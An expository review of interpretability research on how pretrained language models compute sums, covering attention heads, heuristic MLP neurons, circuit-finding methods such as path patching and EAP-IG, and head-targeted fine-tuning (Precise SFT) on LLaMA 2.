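# What arithmetic fine-tuning changes inside pretrained language models

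## How pretrained models calculate before fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of it. Developers first pretrain the network on a very large body of general text, adjusting its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until its predictions fit that text. Arithmetic fine-tuning is further training on sums or mathematical problems after pretraining. Nobody writes a rule for addition into the network, but many pretrained models complete short sums correctly. Since 2023, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reconstruct a network's computation from its parameters and internal signals, have worked out much of how these models do so.

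Fine-tuning on arithmetic alters a network in which some components already handle sums, so to understand what it changes, we need to know how those components worked before. Most of what we know about them comes from fairly small models with public weights: GPT-J (2021), the Pythia models (2023), and Meta's LLaMA series (2023 and 2024).

### From tokens to logits

A program called a tokenizer splits a prompt into tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. In "42 plus 34 is equal to", a prompt from a study of LLaMA 2 (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2024, *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*), each short common word is usually one token, but the way numbers are split depends on the model. Llama 3 has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999, whereas the original LLaMA's tokenizer treats each digit as a separate token (Stolfo, Belinkov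 and Sachan, 2023, *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*). A Llama 3 model can therefore produce 76 in one step, while a model that works digit by digit has to produce 7 and then 6, so findings about one kind of model may not hold for the other.

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers (32 of them in LLaMA2-7B and Llama-3-8B). A layer never replaces a vector. It adds something to it, and the running sum at each token position is the residual stream. Stolfo and colleagues write the update in GPT-J as

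h(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + a(t, l) + m(t, l)

where h(t, l) is the vector at position t after layer l, a is the contribution of that layer's attention heads, and m is the contribution of its MLP.

An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes a weight for every position up to the current one, then adds a transformed weighted sum of the vectors at those positions to the current vector. One pair of its matrices determines the weights, and another pair determines what the head copies. LLaMA2-7B has 32 heads in every layer, 1,024 in all. The model needs these heads to calculate sums because it predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, which in this prompt holds the word "to". That vector initially contains no information about 42 or 34, and only attention can bring it there.

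An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and has no view of the others. It consists of many neurons, and each neuron i has two vectors, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. With small constant terms left out,

MLP(x) = Σᵢ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where x is the incoming vector and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The product x · kᵢ measures how well the input matches the pattern in the key. The better the match, the more strongly the neuron fires and the more of its value vector it adds to the residual stream. Llama 3 multiplies in one further factor, which leaves this reading intact.

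After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an "unembedding" matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. It then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum to get probabilities. Only the differences between logits affect these probabilities, so a component can make the answer 76 more likely either by raising its logit or by lowering the logits of other tokens. Researchers can also apply the unembedding step to a vector from an intermediate layer to see which token scores highest there. Several works, including *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), use this method, called the logit lens, on arithmetic.

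### Heads bring the numbers, MLPs produce the answer

Stolfo and colleagues gave the first account of what attention blocks and MLPs each contribute to arithmetic. They ran GPT-J on one sum, stored the output of a single attention block or MLP, inserted it into a run on a different sum, and measured how far the probabilities moved towards the first sum's answer. The first MLP had a large effect at the number tokens. The other large effects were at the last position, from attention in layers 11 to 18 and MLPs around layer 20.

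A large effect does not show whether a component carries the operands (the numbers being added) or the result. A second version of the experiment separated the two by using pairs of sums with the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. With these pairs, swapping a component that carries operands should still disturb the output, while swapping one that carries the result should do almost nothing. In GPT-J, the MLPs in the later half of the model, at the last position, accounted for 40.2% of the total MLP effect (on a logarithmic scale) when the results differed and 4.4% when they matched. The attention layers had much the same profile in both settings. Pythia 2.8B and LLaMA 7B showed a similar contrast. GPT-J's late MLPs also mattered far less when the model only had to look up a number in the prompt (8.7%) or recall a fact (4.2%), so their role is not simply to output the next token in any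 task.

Stolfo and colleagues treated each attention layer as a block, whereas Zhang and colleagues studied single heads in LLaMA2-7B. They found that fewer than 5% of heads had a marked effect on sums, and that most of these were between layers 12 and 17. Some, such as head 11 in layer 13, attended to the numbers, and others, such as head 2 in layer 14, attended to "plus" or "+". From layer 17 onwards, the MLP outputs moved closer to the token of the correct answer and further from other numbers. In one example, "4 + 3 =", the top tokens were 3 and 4 at layers 17 and 19, then 6 and 1. From layer 22 on, 7 was the top token, initially with 6 and 8 close behind. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a computer's step-by-step addition, but one sum is weak evidence for that, and the neighbouring numbers have a less orderly explanation, discussed below.

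In Llama-3-8B, attention heads hand over to MLPs surprisingly abruptly. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) removed from each token's vector everything it had picked up from the particular numbers elsewhere in the prompt. On sums of the form A + B + C, they could do this for about the first half of the layers with little loss of accuracy. The last token then needed access to the other tokens in only two layers, and finished the calculation alone. This restricted model still got 99.5% of the sums that the full model gets right. The figure was 85% for two-number addition and 71% for multiplication, so the brief transfer doesn't fully explain every operation. In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) found a similar boundary by switching off attention in the upper layers. Llama-3-8B kept at least 99.9% of its accuracy on three-digit addition when attention was off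 in every layer above about the seventeenth, but accuracy fell to about zero when the switch-off started one layer earlier.

Such a model usually completes "42 plus 34 is equal to" in three steps. Early layers process each token more or less separately. A few heads in the middle layers then copy 42, 34 and "plus" to the position of "to". The MLPs above them use these to produce a high logit for 76.

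### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied what the late MLPs do with the information they receive. They wanted to know whether language models add by a general method, such as column-by-column addition, or recall sums from their training text. They examined Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, all pretrained and without any fine-tuning. The prompts had four tokens, such as "226 − 68 =", with operands from 0 to 300, and the researchers analyzed the mechanism only on prompts that the model completes correctly.

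They began by isolating an arithmetic circuit, the subset of heads and MLPs that accounts for most of the model's behaviour on arithmetic. In Llama3-8B it contains the MLPs plus six heads for addition, subtraction or division, and twenty for multiplication. Three heads serve all four operations. Head 21 in layer 16 copies the first operand to the last position, head 13 in layer 15 copies the second, and head 2 in layer 2 copies the operator, although copying usually happens in the middle layers. Each head copies information only about its own token, not a partial sum. When the researchers replaced the output of everything outside the circuit with an average over many arithmetic prompts, the circuit kept 96% of the full model's performance, measured by the logit of the correct answer. Mamidanna and colleagues measured faithfulness by counting correct answers instead, so the two sets of percentages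 are not directly comparable.

Inside the late MLPs, few neurons matter. About 200 per layer, roughly 1.5%, suffice to preserve the circuit's performance, which makes 3,200 neurons per operation over 16 layers. The set changes with the operation, and some 45% of the important neurons for each are unique to it. To see what a neuron responds to, Nikankin and colleagues plotted its activation for every pair of operands. Many of the plots show a pattern that a person can name:

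- a range, such as a result between 150 and 180;
- a remainder, such as an operand that leaves 2 when divided by 5;
- a digit pattern, such as a result with 6 in the tens place;
- two identical operands;
- for division only, a small set of otherwise unrelated results.

Some of these heuristic neurons are direct, meaning that they fire for certain results and their value vectors raise the logits of those results. One neuron in layer 31 fires for sums around 250, and its value vector most favours the ten numbers from 250 to 259. Others are indirect and respond to a single operand. In one published example, a neuron in layer 16 fires when the first number is between 0 and 50 and when the second is between 0 and 100. The sum 42 + 34 meets both conditions, but the numbers the neuron favours most, led by 922 and 169, are unrelated to the answer, 76. In another, a neuron in layer 17 responds to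 operands that leave remainder 2 when divided by 5, which include 42 but not 34. Nikankin and colleagues interpret such neurons as supplying features of the operands for later layers to use.

These neurons produce the sum together, because their small contributions overlap on one number. None of them computes it alone. Suppose that three direct neurons fire for 42 + 34: one for results between 60 and 90, one for results that end in 6, and one for results divisible by 4. If each adds 3 to the logit of every number that fits its pattern, 76 gains 9 and no other number gains more than 6. These three neurons and the size of the boost are hypothetical, but Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that respond to ranges, digit patterns and remainders.

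| Candidate answer | Between 60 and 90 | Ends in 6 | Divisible by 4 | Total added to logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 72 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 74 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **76** | 3 | 3 | 3 | **9** |
| 86 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 96 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Only 76 fits all three patterns. Its logit is 3 higher than those of 66, 72, 86 and 96, which makes it about twenty times as probable as any of them, although each neuron alone favours many wrong answers as much as the right one. A real model uses far more neurons for a sum, each with a smaller and less regular effect. Range neurons would also explain what Zhang and colleagues saw in "4 + 3 =", since a neuron that favours a range of small results raises the logits of 6 and 8 along with 7.

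In the toy example, removing the "divisible by 4" neuron leaves 66, 76 and 86 tied. Nikankin and colleagues ran a similar test on real models, removing all the neurons of one heuristic type at a time. On sums that fit the heuristic, accuracy fell by 29% on average from a starting level of 95%, and it fell by less on other sums. The drop is clear but partial, as one would expect if several unrelated heuristics support each answer. In a second test, they removed the neurons whose heuristics fit each particular sum. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose heuristics did not fit. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 fitting neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

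"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" calls the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and places it between an algorithm and memory. The model has memorised many rules that each cover some of the possible sums, but it has no procedure that covers them all. Accuracy in the paper's tests differs enormously between models.

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
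| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The division scores of the two older models overstate their ability, because about half of the permitted division prompts have the answer 0. All four models have the same kind of circuit, so a model can have this circuit and still get most sums wrong. To find out why, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that Llama3-8B gets right with 50 that it gets wrong. On average, slightly more heuristic neurons applied to the sums it got wrong, but the total push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker.

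The heuristics call for some caution because Nikankin and colleagues drew up the categories by looking at activation plots, which they acknowledge imposes human ideas on the network. A neuron counts as a match if the rule covers at least 60% of the prompts that activate it most. With many ranges, remainders and digit patterns to try, this threshold is fairly easy to meet, which partly explains why 91% of important neurons could be classified. The knockout results are stronger evidence, because arbitrary labels would not have produced them. The study covers only models that give a multi-digit number its own token, and Nikankin and colleagues say that digit-by-digit models might work differently. Other researchers describe arithmetic in such models through number vectors that contain waves of fixed period, which Nikankin and colleagues regard as one part of the same mechanism.

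Their main prompts used only symbols, so the findings may not apply to sums in words such as "42 plus 34 is equal to". Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) partly addressed this in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, using three Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They ranked the important neurons separately for symbols, Python code and short word problems, and kept those that appeared in all three rankings. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they took sums that it solved in code or in words but failed in symbols, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% in multiplication. The shared neurons were therefore present in the failed runs but had the wrong activations.

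In their census of the shared addition neurons on symbolic prompts, 808 neurons matched a digit pattern in the result, 596 a remainder of the result and 387 a range of results, while 222 matched a digit pattern in an operand and 167 a range of operand values. One neuron can fall into several groups. The labels carried over between formats less well than the neurons did. Only 54% of the shared addition neurons received exactly the same set of labels in all three formats, compared with about 20 to 25% of the shared neurons for the other operations, although the sets overlapped well above chance.

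### What fine-tuning could do to these parts

Nikankin and colleagues compared checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 of pretraining to the final step, 143,000, and found that the finished model's heuristic neurons appeared gradually. At each earlier checkpoint, the ones already present accounted on average for 79% of what all heuristic neurons contributed. The researchers found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier, different method. Fine-tuning continues training from the end of this process on a much narrower range of text.

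Fine-tuning comes in two common forms. Full fine-tuning may change every parameter of the pretrained model, shifting each one slightly in the direction that reduces the error on each training example. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains two small matrices, A and B, whose product is added to a weight matrix W to give W + BA. B is tall and thin, and A is short and wide. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers; with an inner dimension of 8, A and B together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Both forms keep the same heads and neurons in the same places, so researchers can compare the fine-tuned model with the original part by part.

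Such a comparison could come out in three ways. One is that fine-tuning strengthens the existing parts. The same heads would still bring 42, 34 and "plus" to the last position, and the same neurons would fire for the same patterns, but together they would raise the logit of 76 further above those of other answers.

Fine-tuning might instead keep most of the heads and MLPs that compute 42 + 34 but change the edges between them, the connections through which one component's output feeds into another. For example, a late MLP might come to depend on a head whose output had no effect on it in the pretrained model.

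Fine-tuning might instead create a new procedure. Components that had no part in addition would begin to contribute, or those already involved would compute something different. For 42 + 34, for example, they might add column by column, computing 2 + 4 and then 4 + 3, and carrying when needed. The pretrained model's heuristic neurons would then no longer account for the answer 76.

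## Finding the components that carry arithmetic

To learn whether fine-tuning strengthens, rewires or replaces the components that compute a sum such as 42 + 34, researchers first need to identify those components. They also need to do this for targeted fine-tuning, which updates only components chosen beforehand. Researchers cannot tell from the raw parameters of a model such as LLaMA2-7B which of its 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLPs matter for sums, so they disturb a component and measure how the answer changes, or estimate how it would change.

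### Path patching

Zhang and colleagues used path patching, which replaces one component's output with its output on a prompt without the sum. For addition, they generated 10,000 sentences from 36 templates and kept those the model completed correctly. They paired each sentence with one that has the same structure but no calculation. For example, "3 + 5 =" became "3 < 5 =", and "42 plus 34 is equal to" became "42 nothing 34 is equal to". LLaMA 2 writes numbers digit by digit, so both prompts in the second pair also include 7, the first digit of the answer, and the correct next token is 6.

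To test one head on one pair, they proceeded as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the output of every head.
2. Run the sum again, but at the last token replace the chosen head's output with its stored output from the "nothing" prompt.
3. Hold all other heads at their stored outputs from the sum, and let the MLPs recompute.
4. Read the logit of the correct token.

The head's score is the relative change in that logit,

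s = (patched logit − original logit) / original logit

averaged over all pairs. Suppose that the logit of 6 is 20.0 in the normal run and 17.2 after the patch. Then s = (17.2 − 20.0) / 20.0 = −0.14, a drop of 14%. If patching another head only lowers the logit to 19.6, that head scores −2%. These logits are invented.

Step 3 freezes the other attention heads because, if later heads could react to the patch, the score would mix this head's contribution with theirs. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which used the procedure to study how GPT-2 small completes sentences about people, notes that freezing removes every path that runs through another attention head. A head that works only by influencing a later head therefore scores about zero. The MLPs must be able to respond to the patch because they turn the operands into an answer, so a head that brings 42 to the last position affects the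 logit of 6 mainly through them. Zhang and colleagues describe this step inconsistently. The algorithm in their main text freezes every other component, including the MLPs, while their appendix lets the change pass through the MLPs. Only the appendix version fits their finding that heads supply the operands and MLPs do the calculation.

The score can also change when the model's predictions don't. If a patch lowered every token's logit by 2.8, the predictions would stay the same, but the head would still score −14%. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) avoids this problem by using the difference between the logits of the correct token and one particular wrong token. This works best when the altered prompt has a definite answer of its own, such as "42 plus 31" rather than "42 nothing 34".

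Zhang and colleagues call an attention head a key head if patching it lowers the correct logit by more than 5%. LLaMA2-7B has at most 51 key heads, fewer than 5% of its heads. The strongest is head 12.22 (head 22 in layer 12, counting from 0), and patching it lowers the correct logit by 14.0%. They place most key heads in layers 12 to 17, which is a loose summary, since only five of the ten strongest heads they list for their own prompts are in those layers. The others are in layers 11, 18, 22 and 30. MLPs up to layer 16 have almost no effect on the logit, and later ones change it by about 10%. Addition and subtraction rely on nearly the same heads, while multiplication and division involve more of them. LLaMA2-13B and Mistral-7B also have a sparse set of key heads in their middle layers.

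### What a knockout can and cannot show

To test how much the model depends on the high-scoring heads as a group, Zhang and colleagues used knockout. They disabled heads cumulatively, adding one at a time in order of path-patching score, by replacing each head's output with its average over the prompts without sums. Accuracy fell steeply, and disabling the ten highest-scoring heads cut it by 69%. When they disabled heads in random order, accuracy stayed within about 2% of its starting level.

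The damage extended to SVAMP, a set of elementary word problems, where accuracy fell from 34.7% to 11.8%. On the humanities questions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy barely changed, from 42.9% to 42.6%. The key heads therefore matter much more for calculation than for recalling facts about history or law.

The random order is a fairly weak baseline because it draws heads from all 32 layers, and most heads have little effect on sums. A stricter control would disable random heads from layers 12 to 17 only, since disturbing anything there might interfere with the transfer of numbers to the last token.

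Knockout experiments show that the pretrained model needs these heads for sums it can already solve, but not that training them is the best way to improve it. Zhang and colleagues discarded the sums that the model got wrong, which are the ones fine-tuning is supposed to fix. A head that copies a number such as 42 perfectly is indispensable, but training cannot improve its copying, and the errors may arise in the MLPs. Nikankin and colleagues measured a weaker push towards the correct answer on sums that Llama3-8B got wrong, which is at least compatible with errors arising there. Training might also make other heads useful for sums, since their harmless removal shows only that the model does not use them now. To find out whether the choice of heads matters for training, researchers need to compare training the located heads with training an equal number of random ones.

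### Setting one head at a time to zero

A simpler search needs no paired prompts. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, set all the parameters of each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-7B, Meta's 2023 predecessor of LLaMA2-7B, to zero, one head at a time. For each head, they measured the model's accuracy on 1,600 two-digit problems, which covered all four arithmetic operations and included some with numbers written as words.

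Llama-7B answers 74.8% of these sums correctly. For 976 of the heads, zeroing changed accuracy by at most 2 points. Zeroing lowered accuracy by 10 points or more for only three heads, and zeroing head 17.22 alone lowered it to 53.4%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with each of the five most important heads set to zero.

| Head set to zero | All sums | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
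|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8 | 96.8 | 94.4 | 56.6 | 51.4 |
| 17.22 | 53.4 | 42.9 | 72.3 | 50.5 | 48.2 |
| 15.9 | 62.1 | 83.2 | 84.6 | 50.9 | 29.5 |
| 14.19 | 62.7 | 92.5 | 93.2 | 51.3 | 13.8 |
| 15.23 | 68.1 | 89.7 | 86.5 | 52.3 | 43.8 |
| 16.1 | 68.7 | 91.6 | 79.1 | 56.9 | 47.1 |

The heads are specialised by operation. Without head 17.22, the model loses more than half of its accuracy on two-digit addition but hardly any on division, and without head 14.19 the reverse happens. No single head matters much for multiplication. The same search in GPT-J found that arithmetic was less concentrated in individual heads. The largest drop in accuracy from losing one head was from 74.5% to 63.6%, for head 7.0, and one of the three most important heads was in layer 0.

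Yu and Ananiadou propose that these heads store one-digit facts such as 5 + 2 = 7, because the loss is about as large for one-digit sums as for two- and three-digit ones, and about as large for sums with a carry as for those without one. However, the same pattern would appear if head 17.22 only passed the operands to the last token, since every sum needs them. For "3 + 5 =", setting the head to zero reduced the activation of neuron 3696 in layer 28, whose value vector favours "8" and "eight", from 6.21 to 0.95. This drop is consistent with both explanations, because the neuron would lose input in either case.

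### Why the two searches pick different heads

None of the five heads in the table is among the ten strongest that Zhang and colleagues list. The simplest explanation is that the studies used different models, Llama-7B and LLaMA2-7B, which Meta trained separately. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, since swapping the parameters of heads 9 and 22 in the same layer would not change a model's output. There is therefore no reason to expect head 15.9 in one model to match head 15.9 in the other. Depth is a better basis for comparison, and the two studies roughly agree on it, with all five of Yu and Ananiadou's top heads in layers 14 to 17.

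Setting heads to zero and path patching might give different results even on the same model. Setting a head to zero changes its output at every token, and the change passes through all later heads. Path patching changes a head's output only at the last token and blocks routes through other heads. A head that prepares information early on, such as GPT-J's important head in layer 0, could therefore have a large effect when set to zero but none under path patching.

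Patching and zeroing also remove different information. The prompt "42 nothing 34" still contains both numbers. If a head copied 42 the same way in both prompts, patching it would change nothing, and it would score zero despite carrying an operand. Zeroing removes the operand and reveals such a head. But zeroing can exaggerate a component's importance. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) repeats an earlier warning that a zero output may be unlike anything the rest of the network normally receives, so the model can break even when the disabled component was unimportant.

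Finally, Zhang and colleagues measured a logit, while Yu and Ananiadou measured accuracy. Intervening on a head can lower the correct logit by 14% without changing any answers if the model was already confident. Yu and Ananiadou acknowledge that different interventions may produce different results. Running both searches on the same model and the same sums would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method, but neither team did this.

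### Scoring every connection at once

Both searches rank components but not the edges between them, which fine-tuning might also change. Every component reads from the residual stream, so it has an edge from each component before it. GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 32,491 edges by Hanna and colleagues' count. The same method gives about 1.6 million for LLaMA2-7B, and patching each edge separately would take that many runs for every prompt.

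Edge attribution patching estimates all these effects from a few runs. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ ∇ᵥL(s)

- s is the original or "clean" prompt, such as 42 + 34, and its partner with a different answer is the "corrupted" prompt.
- zᵤ is the output vector of u on the clean prompt, and z′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted one.
- L is the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse.
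- ∇ᵥL(s) is the gradient of the loss at v's input: for each entry of that vector, how fast the loss changes when the entry changes.
- The symbol ᵀ means that matching entries of the two vectors are multiplied and the products added.

The score multiplies a distance by a slope to estimate how much the loss would rise if v received u's corrupted output. The method needs little compute. A single backward pass, which training also uses to obtain gradients, gives the slope at the input of every component, and one further run on each prompt gives the outputs of all components. Each edge then takes one dot product. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that this method recovered known circuits better on average than earlier automated methods.

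The estimate fails when the slope at the clean prompt is misleading. Suppose u's output is a single number, 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Suppose also that the loss has a slope of −4 when this number is 0, and that the slope rises linearly to 0 at 0.8 and stays at 0 from there to 1. Corrupting the edge would raise the loss by 1.6, but the slope at 1 is zero, so the edge gets a score of zero and drops out of the circuit.

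Hanna and colleagues corrected this by averaging the slope over several points between the two prompts. Their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), uses the score

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)) / ∂zᵥ , for k = 1 to m

Without a subscript, z and z′ are the clean and corrupted vectors of the prompt's tokens as they enter the model, zᵥ is the input of v, and m is the number of steps. With m = 5, the model processes five blends, from 20% clean to fully clean. If u's output changes in proportion to the blend, the slopes in the example are −3, −2, −1, 0 and 0. Multiplying their average, −1.2, by the distance (0 − 1) gives 1.2. That is still below 1.6, but the edge now has a nonzero score. The gradient calculations take five times as long, but their number does not grow with the number of edges.

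On six tasks in GPT-2 small, none of them plain arithmetic, EAP-IG circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as circuits from the single-slope method. Circuits found by patching every edge exactly did better than both on some tasks.

Single-slope estimates can also be wrong for heads and neurons, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) provides a test for this. Most of the error comes from the change in slope between the clean and corrupted values, which Zhang and Wang calculate along the direction of the patch. If the resulting correction is about as large as the estimate, the estimate may even have the wrong sign. They propose screening all components with little computation, then using more only on those that fail the test. On Llama-3.1-8B, a multi-step version of the correction reduced the error by up to 82%.

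### Checking and comparing circuits

A list of high-scoring edges is only a proposal for an arithmetic circuit. To test it, researchers run the model on clean prompts but feed corrupted activations through every edge outside the circuit. Faithfulness measures how much of the model's behaviour survives. Hanna and colleagues define it as

(m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is now the circuit's score on the task, b the full model's score on clean prompts and b′ its score on corrupted ones. If the full model scores 8 on clean prompts and 2 on corrupted ones, and the circuit scores 6.5, faithfulness is 4.5/6, or 75%. A circuit with no edges would score 2 and have a faithfulness of zero.

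Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, applied EAP-IG to arithmetic but used a different formula for faithfulness, 1 − |F(M) − F(C)| / F(M), where F(M) is the model's performance and F(C) the circuit's. This formula subtracts no baseline, so the same numbers would give 81% and the empty circuit would get 25%. Percentages from the two formulas are not comparable. With 5% of the edges in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, they found a faithfulness of 77.5% for addition and subtraction before fine-tuning. That model got only 46.9% of sums with numbers up to 100 right, so a faithful circuit may also reproduce the model's mistakes.

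Wang and colleagues compare two circuits, such as those from before and after fine-tuning, using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. For example, a small circuit might have head A feeding MLP 1, head B feeding MLP 2, and both MLPs feeding the output. If A feeds MLP 2 and B feeds MLP 1 after training, with the rest unchanged, two edges are in both circuits and six are in at least one, so the edge overlap is 2/6, or about 0.33. The component overlap is 1, since both circuits contain the same heads and MLPs.

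For comparison, two random selections of 5% of a model's edges would have an overlap of about 0.03. An overlap below 1 may only mean that some edges fell just above the cut-off in one run and just below it in the next. Wang and colleagues estimated this instability by altering 10% to 90% of the prompts, finding the circuit again and computing its overlap with the original. Circuits were much more stable in the pretrained model than in one with random parameters. Hanna and colleagues show that a circuit can contain most of the components of a known circuit and still reproduce the model's behaviour poorly, so overlap cannot replace faithfulness.

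Once a circuit's components have been found, explaining what each one does is still largely manual, according to Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*. They gave language model agents the ten components of Mamidanna and colleagues' circuit for three-number addition in Llama-3-8B. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight correctly. Because the circuit was already published, the agent may have recalled some of the answer, a risk that Khan and colleagues acknowledge for naturally trained models.

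### Choices before training

The components these methods find depend on the practitioner's choices, starting with the prompts. Prompts such as "3 + 5 =" may be too narrow if the goal is to improve a model's performance on word problems. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their search on school word problems, only six of the ten strongest heads were the same. The search prompts should also stay out of the training set. Wang and colleagues used 80% of their examples for fine-tuning and the remaining 20% for finding circuits and measuring accuracy.

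The corrupted prompt determines which kind of component is easiest to detect. Replacing "plus" with "nothing" or "minus" keeps the operands the same and favours components that depend on the operation, while replacing 34 with 31 favours components that carry the second number. Finding the whole circuit requires both kinds of change. Replacing a number also leaves a valid sum with a different answer, which is the sort of text the model normally processes. This is less certain for "42 nothing 34".

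The scores have no natural gap at which to set a threshold, so Zhang and colleagues' 5% is a convention. A cut-off of 3% would give a longer list of key heads. For circuits, one can use faithfulness as a check, adding edges until the circuit reproduces enough of the model's behavior. Hanna and colleagues aimed for at least 85% faithfulness with 1 to 2% of the edges of GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues used 5% of the edges because their tasks were harder and their model larger, and they accepted any faithfulness above 70%.

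The last decision is whether to select heads, neurons or edges, which affects how much of the model training will change. A head in LLaMA2-7B has about 2.1 million parameters, and an MLP has about 135 million, or 64 times as many. A single neuron has only about 12,000, but the model has over 350,000 neurons, too many to patch one at a time. Yu and Ananiadou instead estimated each neuron's importance from how much its output raises the probability of the answer. On one-digit addition and subtraction in Llama-7B, disabling the top 99 neurons for each sum removed all correct answers, while disabling all the other neurons in layers 17 to 31 removed only 3.9% of them. Edges give the most detailed picture, but they have no parameters. An edge is the match between what one component writes and what another reads, so training can change it only by updating a component at one end.

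## Training only the arithmetic heads

Zhang and colleagues ranked the heads that LLaMA 2 uses for sums, then trained the top-ranked ones and left the rest of the model unchanged. They call this method Precise SFT. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, which means training on problems with known solutions. They tested it on LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B. Small models now score far higher on the same kinds of problem, but researchers still use the method.

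### How Precise SFT works

Zhang and colleagues took the 32 heads with the strongest path-patching scores. In LLaMA2-7B, that is about 3% of all 1,024 heads.

Of a head's four matrices, the query and key matrices set its attention weights, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies. In LLaMA2-7B, a residual stream vector has 4,096 entries, and a head works in a smaller space of 4,096 / 32 = 128 entries. Each of the four matrices therefore measures 4,096 by 128, and the trained set contains

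32 heads × 4 matrices × 4,096 × 128 = 67,108,864 parameters

or about 1% of the model. LLaMA2-13B has longer vectors, with 5,120 entries, but also 40 heads per layer, so a head again works with 128 entries. Its 32 trained heads contain about 84 million parameters, or 0.65% of the model.

The model stores the matrices of all heads in a layer side by side, as one large query matrix, one large key matrix and so on. Training head 12.22 alone means updating a strip 128 entries wide in each of layer 12's four matrices and leaving the other 31 strips unchanged. A training step works as follows:

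1. Run the whole model on a batch of problems and compute the loss on their solutions.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the parameters of the selected heads.
3. Multiply the gradient by H/h, where H is the number of heads in the layer and h is the number of selected heads in that layer.
4. Change each selected parameter w to w − ηg, where g is its rescaled gradient and η is the learning rate, here 0.00002.

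Step 3 multiplies the gradient by 8 in a layer with four selected heads out of 32, and by 32 in a layer with only one. This is probably meant to keep a layer's total change from shrinking when few of its heads are trainable. The effect depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates. With the plain rule in step 4, a factor of 32 makes the update 32 times as large. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so a constant factor largely cancels out.

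Zhang and colleagues combined the training problems from four datasets of word problems: GSM8K (school problems that take several steps), AddSub (short addition and subtraction problems), SingleEq (problems solved with one equation), and SVAMP (elementary problems with varied wording). They trained the model for two epochs with a batch size of 128, and ran full fine-tuning with the same settings for comparison.

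In this default version, the MLPs stay frozen. The heuristic neurons that raise the logit of 76 for 42 + 34 keep their key and value vectors, but they may fire more or less strongly because the trained heads change their input. If a neuron's poor parameters cause a wrong sum, head training can only compensate by changing that neuron's input. Precise SFT can also train selected MLPs, in which case it updates all their parameters.

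### Results on LLaMA 2

The table gives accuracy in percent before training, after full fine-tuning and after Precise SFT. The first four rows are the word problems. MMLU is the broad test of knowledge used in the knockout experiment, and CSQA is a question-answering test without mathematics.

| Test | 7B before | 7B full | 7B Precise SFT | 13B before | 13B full | 13B Precise SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
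| GSM8K | 14.6 | 24.6 | **27.4** | 28.7 | 44.6 | **46.3** |
| AddSub | 30.5 | **53.7** | 50.6 | 33.7 | **62.2** | 61.1 |
| SingleEq | 65.4 | 68.2 | **69.7** | 76.6 | 79.8 | **82.2** |
| SVAMP | 34.7 | 50.3 | **55.8** | 45.7 | 62.8 | **66.6** |
| MMLU | 46.0 | 40.5 | **46.4** | 54.8 | 50.2 | **55.0** |
| CSQA | 59.8 | 54.0 | **59.6** | 67.3 | 62.0 | **67.2** |

Averaged over the four sets of word problems, Precise SFT raised accuracy by 14.6 points in the 7B model and 17.9 points in the 13B model, compared with 12.9 and 16.2 points for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning also lowered MMLU and CSQA scores by about 5 points in both models, while Precise SFT changed them by no more than half a point.

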